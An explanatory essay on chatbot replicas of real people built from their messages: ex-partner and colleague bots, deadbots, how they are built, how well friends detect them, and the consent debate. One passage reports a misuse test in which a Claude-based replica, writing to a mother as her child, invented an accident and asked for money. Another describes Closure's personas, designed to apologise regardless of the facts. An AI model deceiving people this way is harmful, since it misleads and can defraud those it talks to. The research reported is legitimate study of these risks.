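# Simulating real people from their messages: consent and harm

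## What a replica made from someone's messages is

A replica is a chatbot, voice or avatar that imitates one real person. It is usually made from chat logs, emails, posts, photographs and recordings that the person left in other people's phones and inboxes. Companies sell replicas, but a private individual can also make one in a night from a few years of someone's messages. Nothing in the process requires the agreement of the person being imitated.

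A free Chinese tool called ex.skill (前任.skill), which imitates a former romantic partner, drew wide attention to the practice in the spring of 2026. The user types a command, gives the ex a codename, answers some questions about the ex's personality and the course of the relationship, and then supplies material about them. The project's page, *Ex-Partner.skill*, in a copy credited to a user called T_T, recommends an exported chat history from WeChat, China's main messaging app. The tool also accepts logs from the older chat service QQ, screenshots of social media posts, photographs (whose embedded dates and locations help to build a timeline) and the user's own recollections. Only the codename is required, so a user with no messages can still create an "ex" entirely from their own account of the person.

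The tool produces a written profile in two parts, which a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) reads before it answers. One part records the relationship's places, inside jokes and how fights usually went. The other describes a persona in five layers: hard rules, identity, speech style, emotional patterns and behaviour in the relationship. In a sample chat on the page, the replica answers a question about the first date by mentioning some terrible pasta and adding that the restaurant has since closed, a detail that an old chat log would rarely show. If a reply seems wrong, the user types that the ex wouldn't say that, and the tool amends the profile. The delete command has a gentler alias, "let-go". A warning near the top of the page restricts the project to reflection and emotional healing and prohibits harassment, stalking and invasion of privacy.

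### From colleagues to exes

The design came from colleague.skill, an office tool that Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built in late March 2026 to preserve his team's institutional memory, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). The reasons behind old decisions tend to be lost when a teammate leaves. The project page, *colleague.skill* (titanwings, 2026), published under Zhou's online handle, offered to turn the departed person's workplace messages, documents and emails into an AI that "actually works like them". Its sample engineer even dodges blame for a bug.

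The project spread very fast. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) counted more than 10,000 stars in five days on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where a star is roughly a bookmark. The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) reported 6,600 for the same period. By August the project had passed 20,000. Adding a star takes one click, so these numbers measure curiosity much better than use. Dozens of spin-offs followed for replicating bosses, academic supervisors and users themselves. One of the spin-offs, ex.skill, was out by 8 April.

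Xiaoman, the developer of ex.skill, says in *分手后最狠的一招* (2026), a feature on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), that she first made the tool because she wanted to talk to her late grandmother. Colleague.skill then prompted her to release it, and after some thought she chose to introduce it through the former partner. An ex, she reasoned, is someone once very close who can no longer come back into one's life, but is easier to approach than a dead relative.

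Zhou had cautioned against using his tool to "copy" people, Zhang (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post in *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating*, but his own project moved in that direction. In *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, the technical paper on the system, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) described a "relationship" setting alongside the ones for colleagues and celebrities. They named non-consensual simulation, misuse of private chats and emotional overattachment as risks, called for "explicit participation", and did not claim that the results faithfully reproduce anyone. By August the project had been renamed Distilly, and its page, *colleague-skill* (2026), advertised profiles of exes, partners, parents and friends. The page's demonstration for this group is a replica of someone the user has a crush on, built from half a year of chat logs. When the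 user asks whether it thought about them today, it replies that it did, a little. The page's three steps for making a profile do not include asking the person.

### What users and critics reported

Most information about the users comes from their own posts, retold by journalists. One woman in the 凤凰网 feature exported her chats a year and a half after a break-up, and the replica greeted her with a nickname that only her ex had used. Some users found the replies too quick to be convincing and added a delay of several minutes. Others connected the replica to WeChat, so that a contact they had deleted long ago reappeared with a small "AI" label after the name. One user estimated that the tone was about 75 percent similar. Another found the tone very close but the replica easier to win over than the real person.

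Some users came away better off. Zhang quoted one who could finally say what had gone unsaid and another who realised the ex had never been as ideal as they remembered. A third user Zhang quoted uploaded thousands of chat logs and went through a second break-up, this time with the software, which she said gave her the strength to move on. The feature on Phoenix describes darker cases. One woman's replica produced a message to the effect that the man who betrayed her was "dead" and that it had been with her all along. Another user held a finger over the delete button for a long time but could not press it.

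It is hard to tell how many of these stories are true and how many repeat a popular joke. The feature includes a user who fed in more than 100,000 messages from a four-year relationship and was told that their partner had never loved them. Almost the same line was already a meme three months earlier, when City News Service quoted it from someone who claimed to have uploaded 20 gigabytes of screenshots and spent $300. In TechRadar's *I thought AI girlfriends were unsettling*, the journalist Becca Caddy wondered whether the trend was widespread or the work of a few vocal content creators. At least some people paid for help with installation, for which Zhang reported fees of 25 to 45 yuan (about $3.70 to $6.60).

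Critics worried first about the users. Amy Sutton, a therapist whom Caddy interviewed, called heartbreak "a kind of living death" because the lost person is still alive but out of reach, and she feared that software designed to hold attention would keep people stuck in their grief. Wanqiu, a marriage consultant in Guangdong, told Zhang that missing an ex is not cheating, but that a digital ex could get in the way of a real relationship. The people being copied got less attention, and none of the coverage includes an interview with an ex who found out. Zhong, a Guangdong lawyer, warned in Zhang's report that using an ex's chat records without consent could break personal information law. *Distilling Persons into Agents*, an April 2026 blog survey of six such projects, says that a departed colleague did not agree to become a skill and that an ex "definitely did not".

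OECD's *AI-Generated Digital Exes Spark Privacy and Emotional Concerns in China* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the trend as a hazard because no harm had come to light. A program wrote the entry, and the news coverage did not include the exes themselves, so any harm to them was unlikely to show up.

### Who is simulated, and who else is involved

It helps to sort replicas by the real person they imitate, because that largely determines who could be asked for consent and what the message archive contains.

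An **ex-partner bot**, or break-up chatbot, imitates a living former partner. The user could in principle ask that person for consent, but has often lost the standing to do so, and the request might itself be unwelcome contact. The messages are intimate, and the user wrote roughly half of them.

Replicas of colleagues draw on work messages, often from systems the employer controls, and the employer may be the one asking for the replica. A gaming company in Shandong province made a replica of a departing personnel specialist. It answers routine questions and drafts meeting invitations, and a co-worker called it "a bit dumb". City News Service reported that the specialist had agreed to the replica and found it "kind of fun", which makes her case unusual.

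The person simulated may be a stranger to the user, such as a public figure. Developers have built skills of Steve Jobs and Elon Musk from books and interviews, meant to reproduce how the person reasons more than how they would answer a particular friend. The same software also accepts leaked messages from a private person with whom the user has no relationship.

A replica of someone who has died is a **deadbot**, also called a griefbot or deathbot. A user in the 凤凰网 feature made a deadbot of her mother. A hundred days after the death, the bot sent a message in the old WeChat window asking whether she had eaten, and she answered with a photograph of her hotpot.

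These categories overlap. Some people use a tool meant for saying goodbye to replicate a current partner and rehearse arguments.

A replica involves three parties besides the person simulated: the user, correspondents and third parties. The user talks to the replica and usually also supplied the messages. Correspondents are the other people whose messages are in the archive. A chat between two lovers may have none, but colleague.skill can collect from group chats on the workplace app Feishu, which contain messages from every participant. Third parties are people discussed in the messages. Even a two-person log mentions many third parties, such as a friend whose illness or divorce the couple discussed.

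The provider is whoever supplies the technology, and a home-made replica has several. The developer of ex.skill publishes code and doesn't need to see any chats. The company that runs the language model does receive the text, unless the user runs a model on their own machine. A hired installer might see it too. Providers' control over a replica varies widely. Fortune (2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed AI companion services when new Chinese rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and users lost their companions. A profile saved on somebody's laptop does not disappear when a service closes, and its owner can often use it with a different model.

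### Language models, prompts and voice clones

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Its makers then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. It writes a reply by making a prediction, adding the result to the text and repeating. Because the original text came from so many kinds of writer, a model given some of a person's messages will continue in roughly the same style. It has no information about a particular private person until someone supplies it. Where the supplied material has a gap, the model can still produce something plausible in the same voice and an equally confident tone.

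The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. An ex.skill replica exists only in the prompt. A "skill" is a folder of written instructions, in a format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025, and the software loads it into the prompt when the user calls for it. The model itself does not change, so loading a different folder makes it imitate a colleague instead of an ex. The replica is therefore a few pages of readable description that the user can edit, copy or send to a friend. Other builders have the software search the message archive for relevant passages at each turn (retrieval) or train the model itself on the messages (fine-tuning).

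A voice clone is a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person and can speak new sentences. The software learns from recordings how that person sounds, including pitch, timbre and accent, and then turns any text into speech in that voice. Some systems need less than a minute of audio. A human or a language model has to supply the words. The ex.skill page lists no audio among its sources, and its replica answers in text. But the sample ex on that page "sends voice messages at 2am", and anyone with such messages already has the recordings for a clone.

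### Why replicas of the dead belong with the rest

The same tools can simulate a dead grandmother or a living ex, and the motive was also the same, at least in Xiaoman's case. A person can consent only while alive, so if nobody asked the grandmother in time, her consent can never be obtained. That makes its absence harder to ignore than with an ex, whom the user can avoid asking while telling themselves they still could.

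A deadbot concerns the living as well as the dead. A mother's chat history contains messages from her children, and perhaps from her sister and friends, all of whom may be alive and able to object. A replica that comforts one of her children may also imitate her against the wishes of the others. Relatives of the singers Coco Lee and Qiao Renliang objected publicly after internet users recreated them, according to the 凤凰网 feature. After the education influencer Zhang Xuefeng died on 24 March 2026, a skill built from his interviews and writings soon appeared on GitHub, and The World of Chinese reported that its critics were using a new phrase, "cyber tomb raiding".

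### Three views on consent

One view is that someone who makes a replica for private use, from messages they obtained honestly, needs nobody's permission, just as they need none to reread those messages or imagine a reply. A second view is that nobody should make a replica of a person without that person's consent, because people have the right to decide whether others use their manner of speaking and responding. A third view is that consent matters but does not settle whether a replica is acceptable, since even one that its subject welcomed can harm the user, expose correspondents' private information or distress a family.

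Much of the disagreement is about whether talking to a replica is closer to remembering someone or to doing something to them, and whether a person can be wronged by something they never learn about. People also disagree about how far receiving a message entitles someone to reuse it, and whether one person can consent on behalf of everyone else in the archive.

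## How a replica is built from a message archive, and how close it comes

Building a replica more detailed than a quick ex.skill profile takes four steps: exporting the messages, cleaning them, writing a description of the person, and connecting the messages and description to a language model. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) documents each step for a replica of its lead author, a 29-year-old man, and reports a test in which his friends tried to tell the two apart. The paper prints the entire prompt, and the archive was the kind many people accumulate without thinking about it.

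### Exporting and cleaning the messages

Exporting messages takes more patience than skill. WhatsApp has an export button, a free program extracts iMessages from the database on a Mac, and Meta, Tinder and Hinge send users their data on request, as privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR require. The lead author collected 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, in 4,637 conversations with 2,949 people. He wrote 38.9 percent of them, and other people wrote the remaining 265,000 or so. Tinder and Hinge leave the other person's messages out of an export, so services can evidently choose to do this. Since August 2026, a plugin has let ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple Messages directly, without an export.

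Next the lead author removed links, pictures, automated notices and any conversation he judged sensitive. He replaced every sender's name with a code and deleted the key. He had to do the filtering by hand, which meant rereading exchanges with former partners and confidences from close friends, some of whom had since died.

Cleaning an archive can also remove some of the person's habits. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared a volunteer's ten-year archive for training by merging messages sent within two minutes of each other, pairing messages with replies that came within five minutes, and discarding acknowledgements and other replies with little content. These steps are sensible for training, but some people mostly reply "ok", reply the next day, or don't reply. A model trained on these pairs has no example of the person leaving a message unanswered.

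### Describing the person

Chat logs are a poor source of facts that both people already know, such as each other's age or religion, so Wellyanto and colleagues added three documents that only the lead author could supply. He spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography. He took a 120-question test of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the team turned his scores into short verbal descriptions. He also listed his writing habits, including "ok2", Indonesian slang that the model treated as a typo until the team added the list.

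The team had the impression that the autobiography and the list of habits filled real gaps, while the personality scores did little except offset the model's default politeness. They never tested this by running the system with one component missing.

### Prompt, retrieval and fine-tuning

The builder then chooses how the model will access this material, and that choice largely determines which parts of the person the replica reproduces.

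The simplest option is to put a profile and some sample messages in the prompt and tell the model to imitate them. This takes minutes and works with the strongest commercial models, but it reproduces informal style poorly. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five writing samples from each of about 400 ordinary people. The models had some success imitating news articles and emails but did poorly on blogs and forum posts, which are closer to chat. Adding more samples helped little.

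Those were models of the GPT-4o generation. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, ran a similar test on six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with an unusually consistent style, which should make imitation easier, and measured whether each generated text was as close to the reviewer's real writing as two texts by one person usually are. Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but a check for overlap showed that it had copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. Product reviews are very different from text messages, but the test is recent and shows that a good style score can come from copying.

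Retrieval gives the model passages from the archive itself. Wellyanto and colleagues split the conversations into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and used software that turns each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. Whenever a new message arrived, the software converted the current conversation in the same way and added the 50 closest chunks to the prompt. These chunks made up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens. Each call to the model cost 3.9 cents, and a reply took about 25 seconds, including a simulated typing delay.

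This works well for things the person has put in writing, such as opinions, trips and running jokes. It works less well when the relevant passage doesn't resemble the current topic, or when the closest passage is ten years out of date. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) repeatedly got disjointed and outdated memories, so they had a model summarise the archive in three layers. The bottom layer held single conversations, the middle one grouped related experiences, and the top one recorded broad patterns, such as a few years of competitive quizzing. The software started at the top and worked down to the details it needed.

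To fine-tune a model, the builder supplies many stretches of conversation, each ending with a real reply from the person, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make those replies more probable. Both teams that tried this used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Guo and colleagues found that retraining the whole model on the archive made it much worse. Fine-tuning picks up brevity, slang and rhythm that nobody would think to write down in a profile. It is weaker on facts and opinions, and Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject abruptly, probably because people in real chats keep reacting to events outside the chat. Their training runs cost less than $5, and a small model trained on 500 examples did about as well as the best prompted model.

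Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about films and TV shows. The fine-tuned replica's answer was mysteries and sci-fi, given briefly and in the right tone. The retrieval version's answer was mostly action and fantasy, with a mention of *The Lord of the Rings*, in wording that sounded less like the volunteer. A version that combined the two methods answered mostly sci-fi, like *Interstellar*. The team uses the example to contrast style with substance, but it also shows that three replicas built from one archive gave different answers about what the person likes.

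Cloning a voice takes far less material than imitating a writing style. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which imitated a speaker from a three-second recording, and in March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which used 15 seconds. Longer recordings generally give a better likeness, but a single voice message can be enough to start. The clone speaks text that is supplied separately, so even a perfect one can say something the person would never have said.

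### The Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto and colleagues asked whether a judge can tell a machine from a particular friend, rather than from any human being as in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. In their Personal Imitation Game, three people who know each other discuss a set topic in a text chat, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. One is the target, one pretends to be the target, and the third, the interrogator, has ten minutes to work out which is which.

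The team first ran 30 rounds with humans only, and interrogators found the real target in 17, barely more than the 15 expected by chance. The conversation was about elephants, and the result suggests that friends are hard to recognise in a text chat, at least on that kind of topic.

Twenty friends of the lead author then played without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, the replica took his place while a friend tried to imitate him, and the interrogator chose the replica in 7. In another twenty rounds, the lead author played against his replica, and the interrogator chose the author in 13.

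Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and the team offers only as a hypothesis that the replica was better than a friend's impression and worse than the original. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 40 to 89 percent for the first result and from 43 to 82 percent for the second. The true rate in the second case could be 50 percent, meaning that friends can't tell the man from the replica, or 80 percent, meaning that they can tell four times out of five.

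The rules also helped the replica by banning off-topic questions, such as what someone gave the interrogator for a birthday, which a replica with a patchy memory would fail. In the last rounds the lead author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself. But the interrogators in those rounds had already read the replica's messages in an earlier round, so they had some practice with it.

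The replica ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that is now deprecated, so nobody can repeat the study exactly. Friends spotted the replica mostly because it overdid things. One noticed too many emojis, and another noticed that "Yo bruh" turned up three times in the same format. A third said that the real man says "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, not near the start. The replica also tended to sum up everybody's points in one tidy paragraph. It didn't react when a friend called it incompetent, and the friend thought the real man would have pushed back. It brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, which puzzled a friend who wasn't sure the real man had ever been to New York. When the real man mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party, the replica had nothing to add.

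A better prompt might fix some of this. The team instructed the model to stay on topic, which probably made it less likely to argue. Even so, when asked directly afterwards, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

### Friends and strangers as judges

Shi and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 114 participants and replicas of 12 people they knew. Each participant chatted for three minutes, knowing that the other side might be the real person or an AI, and then said which it was. The best replica, a small fine-tuned Llama model with the layered memory, passed as the person 44 percent of the time. The best prompted model, a 2024 version of Claude with the same memory, did so 25 percent of the time. The real people passed only 71 percent of the time, so a replica indistinguishable from the person would score about 71 percent.

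The large commercial models were recognizable because their messages were polished and too enthusiastic. Adding memory to the fine-tuned model raised its pass rate by about two points, well within the margin of error. With memory, the model did better on questions about the person's life and slightly worse on small talk.

Participants who rarely texted the person had trouble telling the replica from them, even if they were siblings or good friends. The only two traits that predicted success were how often participants texted the person and how much experience they had with AI. The method that worked reliably was to ask about the present, such as where the person was or what they had thought of the Super Bowl halftime show. A current model with web search could look up the show, but old messages don't contain the person's current whereabouts.

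Guo and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of friends and strangers as judges. They mixed a volunteer's real reply to a question with replies from several replicas, and asked judges to rank them by how likely each was to be genuine. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile. The strangers ranked one replica's replies above the real ones. The friends ranked the real replies first more often than any replica's, and the difference from the best replica was statistically significant. The best replica combined fine-tuning with a searchable memory. Fine-tuning alone came next, and retrieval or memory alone did worst.

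The exact ranking may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one volunteer and a small model (Qwen2.5-7B). The gap between friends and strangers is easier to believe, because strangers can only judge whether a reply sounds human. Someone who builds a replica of a stranger from leaked messages has no good way to tell whether it is faithful.

The same study found that more history helped up to about eight years of messages and then stopped helping, perhaps because old habits dilute recent ones. This result comes from automatic measures of text overlap, without human judges.

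All three experiments used models released in 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a replica built the same way today would probably fool more friends. It is unclear how many more, because the tests that included newer models measured something else.

### Whether the person would really say it

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between imitating a person's form (their appearance and style) and imitating content (what they might say or do). Friends who chat with a replica for ten minutes mostly judge its form. A user who asks a replica whether it still thinks about them wants content, and the archive may not contain the answer.

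The best evidence on content comes from surveys, because researchers can ask the person and the replica the same new question and compare their answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly 1,800 Americans who had each already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and views. The team gave each person's answers to a language model and told it to respond as that person, creating what is often called a digital twin. They then ran 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers perfectly tracked the differences between people, and 0 would mean that they did not track them at all.

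On an accuracy scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a model given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers given to the twins therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, though they raised the correlation from about 0.15 to 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and tended towards what the model would predict for a typical respondent.

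Other studies report results that look much better. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which collected the original answers, found that twins were 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent of the consistency that people showed when they answered the same questions twice. Park and colleagues reported a similar figure, 85 percent, for twins built from two-hour interviews. It is easy to read too much into these scores, because random guessing gets 63 percent on Peng and colleagues' measure. The interview study also calculated its correlations across one person's answers to different questions, so a twin can score well by giving the answers that are popular with everybody. Peng and colleagues compared different people on the same question, which is a harder test and comes closer to measuring whether a twin is like a particular person.

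Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from the older GPT-4.1. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8, and found that newer ones did better on some measures but were not reliably more useful as stand-ins for individuals. In older data they reanalysed, twins reproduced the average result of a classic experiment on how wording affects choices, but their correlation with individual departures from that average was 0.003. Chatbot training may be part of the reason. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a benchmark on which training raw models to be assistants made them less like human respondents, across several model families.

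Ten years of private messages may well contain more information about how someone would answer a partner than 500 questionnaire items do, but none of these studies tested that. Their results do make it unsafe to assume that a strong model with a lot of personal data will give the person's own answer to a new question.

### When the person simulated is an ex-partner

In the three experiments with friends as judges, the people simulated took part willingly. In the Personal Imitation Game, the target also helped build the replica by writing an autobiography, taking a personality test and listing their verbal habits. An ex-partner simulated from old messages provides none of this extra material.

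The missing test probably matters least, since Wellyanto and colleagues thought it contributed little. Having a model infer the ex's personality from their writing is a weak substitute. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three small models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. Having the posts did not consistently make the models more accurate, and they were least accurate for unusual people. In one set-up, GPT-4's openness scores, on a five-point scale, were off by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter. These are old models, and the posts averaged under 900 words per person, so a newer model with a long chat log should do better. But the errors pull towards the average person, so a replica could lose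 the distinctive traits that people usually miss in an ex.

The missing autobiography is a bigger loss. The user has to fill the gap from memory, as ex.skill invites them to. The replica then includes the user's theory of the ex and of why the ex left, which won't be neutral if the break-up is recent.

Wellyanto and colleagues found that people write differently in different relationships. An early prototype that drew only on family messages was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. A replica of an ex-partner built from the couple's messages should therefore talk the way the ex talked to the user, which is what the user wants. It would be a poor guide to how the ex talks to anyone else, and it would miss whatever the ex has come to think since the break-up, when the messages end.

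Having read thousands of the ex's messages, the user can judge the replica's style better than almost anyone, but they can't check the content. The researchers could compare a replica's answers with the real person in the chat or the real reply on file. If an ex-partner bot says that it regrets leaving, the user has nothing to compare that with. Tools that let the user correct the replica don't help, since the user can only correct it towards what they already believe.

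The evidence also suggests that a replica of an ex will tend to be more forgiving than the ex, although none of the experiments measured this directly. Friends in the Personal Imitation Game noticed that the replica lacked the real man's readiness to argue. Peng and colleagues saw signs that digital twins give more socially desirable answers than people do, and one ex.skill user found the replica easier to win over than the original.

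### Invented statements and repeated secrets

A replica can attribute to someone a statement they never made, and it can also repeat something true that they said in confidence. These problems have different causes, and the precautions against them conflict, though people often discuss them together as privacy problems.

When the archive has gaps, the model fills them with plausible inventions. The prompt in the Personal Imitation Game forbade made-up biographical facts but invited the model to make reasonable assumptions to keep the conversation flowing. From its own reading of the logs, the team concluded that the model seldom fabricated facts. Shi and colleagues recorded a much worse case when they tested for misuse. A replica built on Claude, writing to a mother as her child, told her about a concussion after a car accident and more than $2,000 in medical bills, and asked for money. It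 added that she and the father had helped to pay for the car the year before. The accident was made up, but the detail about the car seems to have come from the person's own history, and a detail like that makes the rest believable.

When a bot imitates an ex-partner, the made-up content is more likely to be a feeling or a confession, such as having had an affair or never having been in love. The ex has no chance to deny it and may never find out about it. The user may half believe it or repeat it to mutual friends.

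A replica can repeat messages from the archive even when it has no gap to fill. Retrieval pastes real messages into the prompt, including other people's, and the model can reproduce any of them. Shi and colleagues found that models, particularly smaller ones, forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong. Gupta and Ishihara found that Gemini 3 Pro copied from sample product reviews, which would be a leak if the samples were private messages. Fine-tuning has a further drawback because it spreads the messages through the model's weights, so the builder can't simply delete one friend's confidences afterwards and would normally have to retrain the model without them.

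Wellyanto and colleagues had a facilitator watch every game, ready to stop it if third-party information came out, and recorded no leaks. This is only partly reassuring, because the lead author had already removed the sensitive conversations and the players were discussing elephants and runaway trains. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, because a friend who hears a story about a divorce and a flooded kitchen can recognize the person without the name.

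How much a leak matters depends on who is talking to the replica. An ex-partner bot built from a couple's chat and used by only one of them mostly repeats what that user has already read. A deadbot built from all the messages on a mother's phone and shared with the family is more dangerous, since it could tell one of her children what she told a friend about a sibling.

To limit invention, a builder can instruct the model to say only what the archive supports, but this makes it more likely to repeat the archive. The builder can also redact secrets, though the model may then invent something to fill the gaps. If the software uses retrieval, it could show the user which old message a reply drew on, so the user could immediately check whether the person had really said it, but this would reveal the private message itself.

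## The view that private use needs no permission

The case for private replicas starts from ordinary freedoms. People don't need an ex's permission to reread the ex's messages, imagine what the ex would say, or write the ex a long letter they never send. The ex sent the messages willingly, the user wrote about half of the conversation, and a replica that only the user talks to reveals nothing to anyone else. Defenders argue that if people may imagine an ex's replies without permission, they may also use a computer to simulate them.

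A consent rule would also burden the user. An ex who could forbid a private replica would have a say in how the user thinks about years of their own life, and enforcing the rule would mean searching people's private files. Data protection law similarly exempts purely personal or family activity (the household exemption).

A puzzle from the philosopher Carl Öhman makes the argument harder to dismiss. As John Danaher explained on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), most people accept ordinary sexual fantasies about a real person but object when someone turns the same fantasy into a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI. Öhman doubted that giving the fantasy a material form could explain the moral difference. Critics of replicas face a similar problem. If imagining a conversation with an ex is innocent, they need to explain what makes it wrong to simulate one with software.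 The puzzle doesn't show that deepfakes are acceptable, since someone could still look for another moral difference or decide that the fantasies are worse than they seem.

### Knowing that the replica is a fiction

The most developed philosophical defence of talking to replicas concerns deadbots. *Communing with the Dead Online* (Krueger and Osler, 2022) argued that these chatbots could help some bereaved people. Krueger and Osler assumed that the dead person had consented, and they set aside replicas of living people, so they were not defending the private-use view as a whole. Their account of what users are doing is still the best support for that view.

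On this account, a bereaved person loses both the person who died and the habits they shared. A partner who asks about your day might back your anger at a colleague or talk you out of it, and either way you understand the day better. Krueger and Osler call these "habits of intimacy" and include conversation, help with managing emotions, and time spent together. A deadbot that answers in a familiar style could restore a little of each. It could also support a continuing bond, the inner relationship that many mourners maintain with the dead. In older theories of grief, often attributed to Freud, mourners were supposed to detach themselves from the dead instead.

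The philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben object that a chatbot replaces the dead person, whereas a photograph helps people remember them. Stokes compares this to buying a new pet of the same breed and giving it the old one's name. Krueger and Osler agree that replacement would be wrong but doubt that most users want it. Users can tell the bot about their day but can feel that it has no day of its own to talk about, which Krueger and Osler call "thin reciprocity".

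Krueger and Osler therefore suggest that users take a fictionalist stance, knowingly playing a game of make-believe. Their main example is Eugenia Kuyda, who built a chatbot of her friend Roman Mazurenko after his sudden death in 2015, partly from thousands of messages they had exchanged. She talked to it as if he were there, without believing that he was. Krueger and Osler compare this to the imaginary conversations people have long held with the dead. A user called Anthony, quoted in *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, described using a bot of his cousin in similar terms: "I'm just talking to a character."

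This is plausible for many users, but the evidence is thin. Krueger and Osler relied on a few quotations, mostly from a 2016 article about the Mazurenko bot, and some of these fit the theory badly. Mazurenko's mother said the bot was helping her get to know her son better, and a friend who asked it for advice felt he was learning about the real man. People don't normally learn facts about a real person from a character they believe to be invented. The mother and the friend may have been right to trust lines that Mazurenko had written, but users of current replicas often can't tell which lines the real person wrote.

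Make-believe is probably harder to sustain with a replica of an ex than with a replica of someone who has died, because the ex could still write to the user, and mourners know they won't get a real reply. A user who asks the replica whether the ex misses them may only be playing, or may be using the answer to decide whether to call.

Fictionalism also describes the user more than the person simulated. A novelist knows that a character is invented, but the neighbour it was based on may still have a complaint.

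### The explanation a former partner owes

Some defenders could go further and say that the ex owes the user something. In *The Right to Associational Freedom and the Scope of Relationship-Dependent Duties*, Betzler (2022) gives the example of Ben, who comes home to a note from Amy, his partner of two years, saying that she has left and he should not try to call. He can't stop wondering what he did wrong. Betzler argues that Amy was free to leave but wronged Ben by the way she did it. He had come to depend on the relationship, partly for his sense of who he is, and Amy's decision gave her power over him. Betzler concludes that Amy owed him notice, honesty, a chance to object and some effort to save the relationship.

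Betzler limited these duties to long-term relationships without abuse and did not think they could oblige anyone to stay for good. In *Ending a special relationship*, a later work on divorce, Betzler (2024) listed a right to an explanation and a right to take part in the decision, alongside the departing partner's freedom to go.

In *The Ethics of Break-Up Chatbots* (2026), Pilar Lopez-Cantero, a philosopher at the University of Antwerp, used Betzler's claim to describe possible benefits of ex-partner bots. If Amy won't explain herself, Ben can still ask a replica his questions and tell it what he never got to say to her. Amy also seems badly placed to complain that he is talking to a machine, since she left without a word.

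But only Amy can give Ben the explanation she owes him, because only she might know why she left. Ben had to guess at her reasons, and a replica would only give him another guess, written in her voice. It is more useful as an audience. Ben can object to it and rage at it, much as he could in a letter he never sends, and this benefit doesn't depend on the replica being accurate.

Lopez-Cantero rejects the duty to give reasons as Betzler states it. In her reply to Betzler, she argued that it offers no guidance to someone who has simply fallen out of love. In *How to Walk Away* (2026), for the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), she added that people pressed for reasons they don't have tend to confabulate, sincerely making some up. The partner may then wrongly conclude that they were the problem. She was writing about people, but the risk looks worse with a replica, which will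 usually supply a reason when asked. She also pointed out that the person who left can come back later, when things have settled, with an honest explanation or an apology. The replica can't do this on their behalf.

### How Closure justifies its product

Closure is a start-up that sells conversations with a simulation of an ex, friend, relative or job recruiter who "ghosted" the user, meaning they cut off contact without explanation. In 404 Media's *This Chatbot Promises to Help You Get Over That Ex*, founder Anna Iokhimovich said a fiancé, a best friend and several recruiters had ghosted her. The company's Reddit advertisement invited people to chat with an AI version of their ex and "finally let it go". Iokhimovich said the product gives users the closure they couldn't get from the real person, then helps them move on, and that unlike other AI companions it doesn't make them "stay and pay".

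These are commercial claims, and the article supports them only with a few happy reviews on a site for launching new products. One reviewer felt content after a simulation of the ex on Closure apologised and "explained himself", though the real ex had done neither.

Closure doesn't need a message archive. The user picks a type of relationship and answers a few questions, such as how the two met, how old the other person is and how things ended. The resulting persona is closer to a stock character than to a replica of a particular person, which weakens the case for asking the ex's permission. The persona's explanations also have almost no basis in fact. Iokhimovich said that the company designed the personas to be apologetic and to avoid confrontation, so a user gets an apology whatever happened.

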